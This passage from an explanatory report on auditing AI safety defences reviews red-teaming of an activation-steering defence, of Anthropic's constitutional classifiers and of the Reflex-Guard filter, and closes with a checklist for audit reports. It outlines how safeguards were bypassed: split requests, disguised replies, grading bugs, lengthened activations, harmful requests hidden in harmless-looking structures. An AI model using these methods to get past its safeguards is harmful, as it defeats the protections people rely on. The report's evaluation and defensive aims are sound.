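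A second attempt placed the action after the model's own reasoning. It also succeeded on 1 of 52 samples, and that success turned out to be a scoring error, but the optimization had stalled on 51 of the samples. Against the undefended model, the optimized texts worked on 29 samples and the plain ones on 34. Since the optimization made the attack less effective even without a defence, the attack was too weak to test one.

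On another model, Qwen3-30B, the gradient attack failed on the same 16 samples in all three runs. If these were 48 independent tests, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be about 6%. Because the runs share samples, Russinovich counts only 16 tests and puts the upper bound at about 21%.

The experiments also show why step size matters when testing a direction inside a model. On 52 samples, parameter manipulation succeeded 81% of the time without the defence, 92% with the defence at low strength, 60% at four fifths of full strength, and 10% at full strength. A tester who tried only the low strength would have concluded that the direction offers no protection.

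An attacker might exploit this steep response by lengthening the activation vector. The defence subtracts a vector of fixed length, so it turns a longer activation less. An activation 25% longer than usual would receive the equivalent of four fifths of the dose. Russinovich tried 14 ways of rewriting the hidden instructions to lengthen their activations, but none lengthened them by more than 1%, so no tested text reached the weak spot that exists in activation space. Russinovich did not test text optimized to have little of the harmful direction in its activations, and lists this as a gap in the evaluation.

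### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers

Human red-teamers are less likely to keep pursuing the wrong route, because they can change their approach when one fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large red-teaming test of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

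This filter was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result does not carry over to a filter that people could use. Sharma and colleagues also note that their participants represent only some of the possible attackers, and that they were paid for answers with half the detail, which gave them less reason to look for stronger attacks. The most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grading, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. One report seemed to have answered everything, but it benefited from a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. Analysing the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

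The absence of universal jailbreaks did not last. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first generation did find one. Cunningham and colleagues then tested a later implementation of the same design, along with three newer ones. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

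| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| An activation probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

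The successful attacks on the oldest design either split a request into pieces that looked harmless on their own or disguised the reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Reading the prompt and reply together makes both kinds of attack easier to detect.

The newest design, which Anthropic built for production use, has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, about a quarter of the oldest design's. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference between the designs could be due to chance. If the oldest and newest designs were equally vulnerable per query, we would still see 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest and one in the newest, or a split even more favourable to the newest, about 15% of the time, given the numbers of queries. This calculation also treats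 queries as independent, although a red-teamer may send thousands while developing one attack. The four systems guarded three different language models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

The third design is the clearest example of a bounty missing an attack. No participant found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. An auditor can't use the bounty's result to put a limit on what a more determined attacker could do, because it only reflects what those participants achieved with their time and incentives.

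### One filter and three attack families

A test set can cover some kinds of attack thoroughly and still hide complete failure on another. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter that turns each prompt into 384 numbers and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability of harm. It blocks anything that scores 0.25 or more. At that threshold it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the main test set. They then tried three families of attack:

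| Attack family | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with meaningless text added | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0.79 |
| Harmful prompts in an encoded form | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Harmful requests inside a harmless-looking structure | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0.05 |

Pooling the families gives a detection rate of 73%, which doesn't match the rate for any of them. The 3/n rule applies to each family separately. Catching all 60 prompts in the first family limits the miss rate for similar prompts to about 5%, but provides no evidence about the miss rate in the third family.

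Ahmed and colleagues call these tests out-of-distribution because the attacks differ from the training data. But the filter checks for all three patterns before the classifier runs, so its designers had these attack families in mind. Without that check, the filter caught only 7% of the encoded prompts. An attack family that the designers hadn't thought of would be a harder test.

Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 prompts in the third family without blocking any of 2,000 harmless ones. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at the same 60 prompts, so it needs testing on new ones. The highest-scoring harmless prompt reached 0.027, only slightly below the threshold.

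The reported scores also contradict each other. The paper reports that most prompts in the third family scored between 0.019 and 0.023, but also that 75% of the family scored at least 0.04, which fits the mean of 0.05. If the lower range is right, a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of the family, and a threshold low enough to catch those prompts would also block at least one harmless prompt. A reader would need the individual scores to tell which figure is right.

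Russinovich's paper gives an example of how choosing a defence by its results on development samples can mislead. On those samples, parameter manipulation succeeded 6.3% of the time against an alternative version of the CounterSteer defence and 12.6% of the time against the original. In a single test planned in advance on 24 new samples, the alternative failed four times and the original once, so Russinovich kept the original.

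### What an audit report has to state

Other people can check a coverage claim only if the audit report gives:

- the exact system tested, including its version, every component between prompt and decision, the thresholds and the number format
- the reachable set, meaning the starting inputs and the changes allowed, with the norm and radius or the full list of edits
- whether each claim rests on a proof, a statistical estimate or a failed search, and for a proof, the region in which its bounds hold
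- the distribution behind any random tests, and how many of the tests were independent
- for each attack, what the attacker knew, how much searching they did, whether the optimization had finished and how well the same attack worked without the defence
- the directions left out of the search, and the longest step tried along them
- results for each attack family separately, with individual scores and the number of decisions that changed
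- which thresholds and settings the auditors chose after seeing the test inputs
- the certified radius and the smallest successful attack for each input, including the inputs where the gap between them remains open
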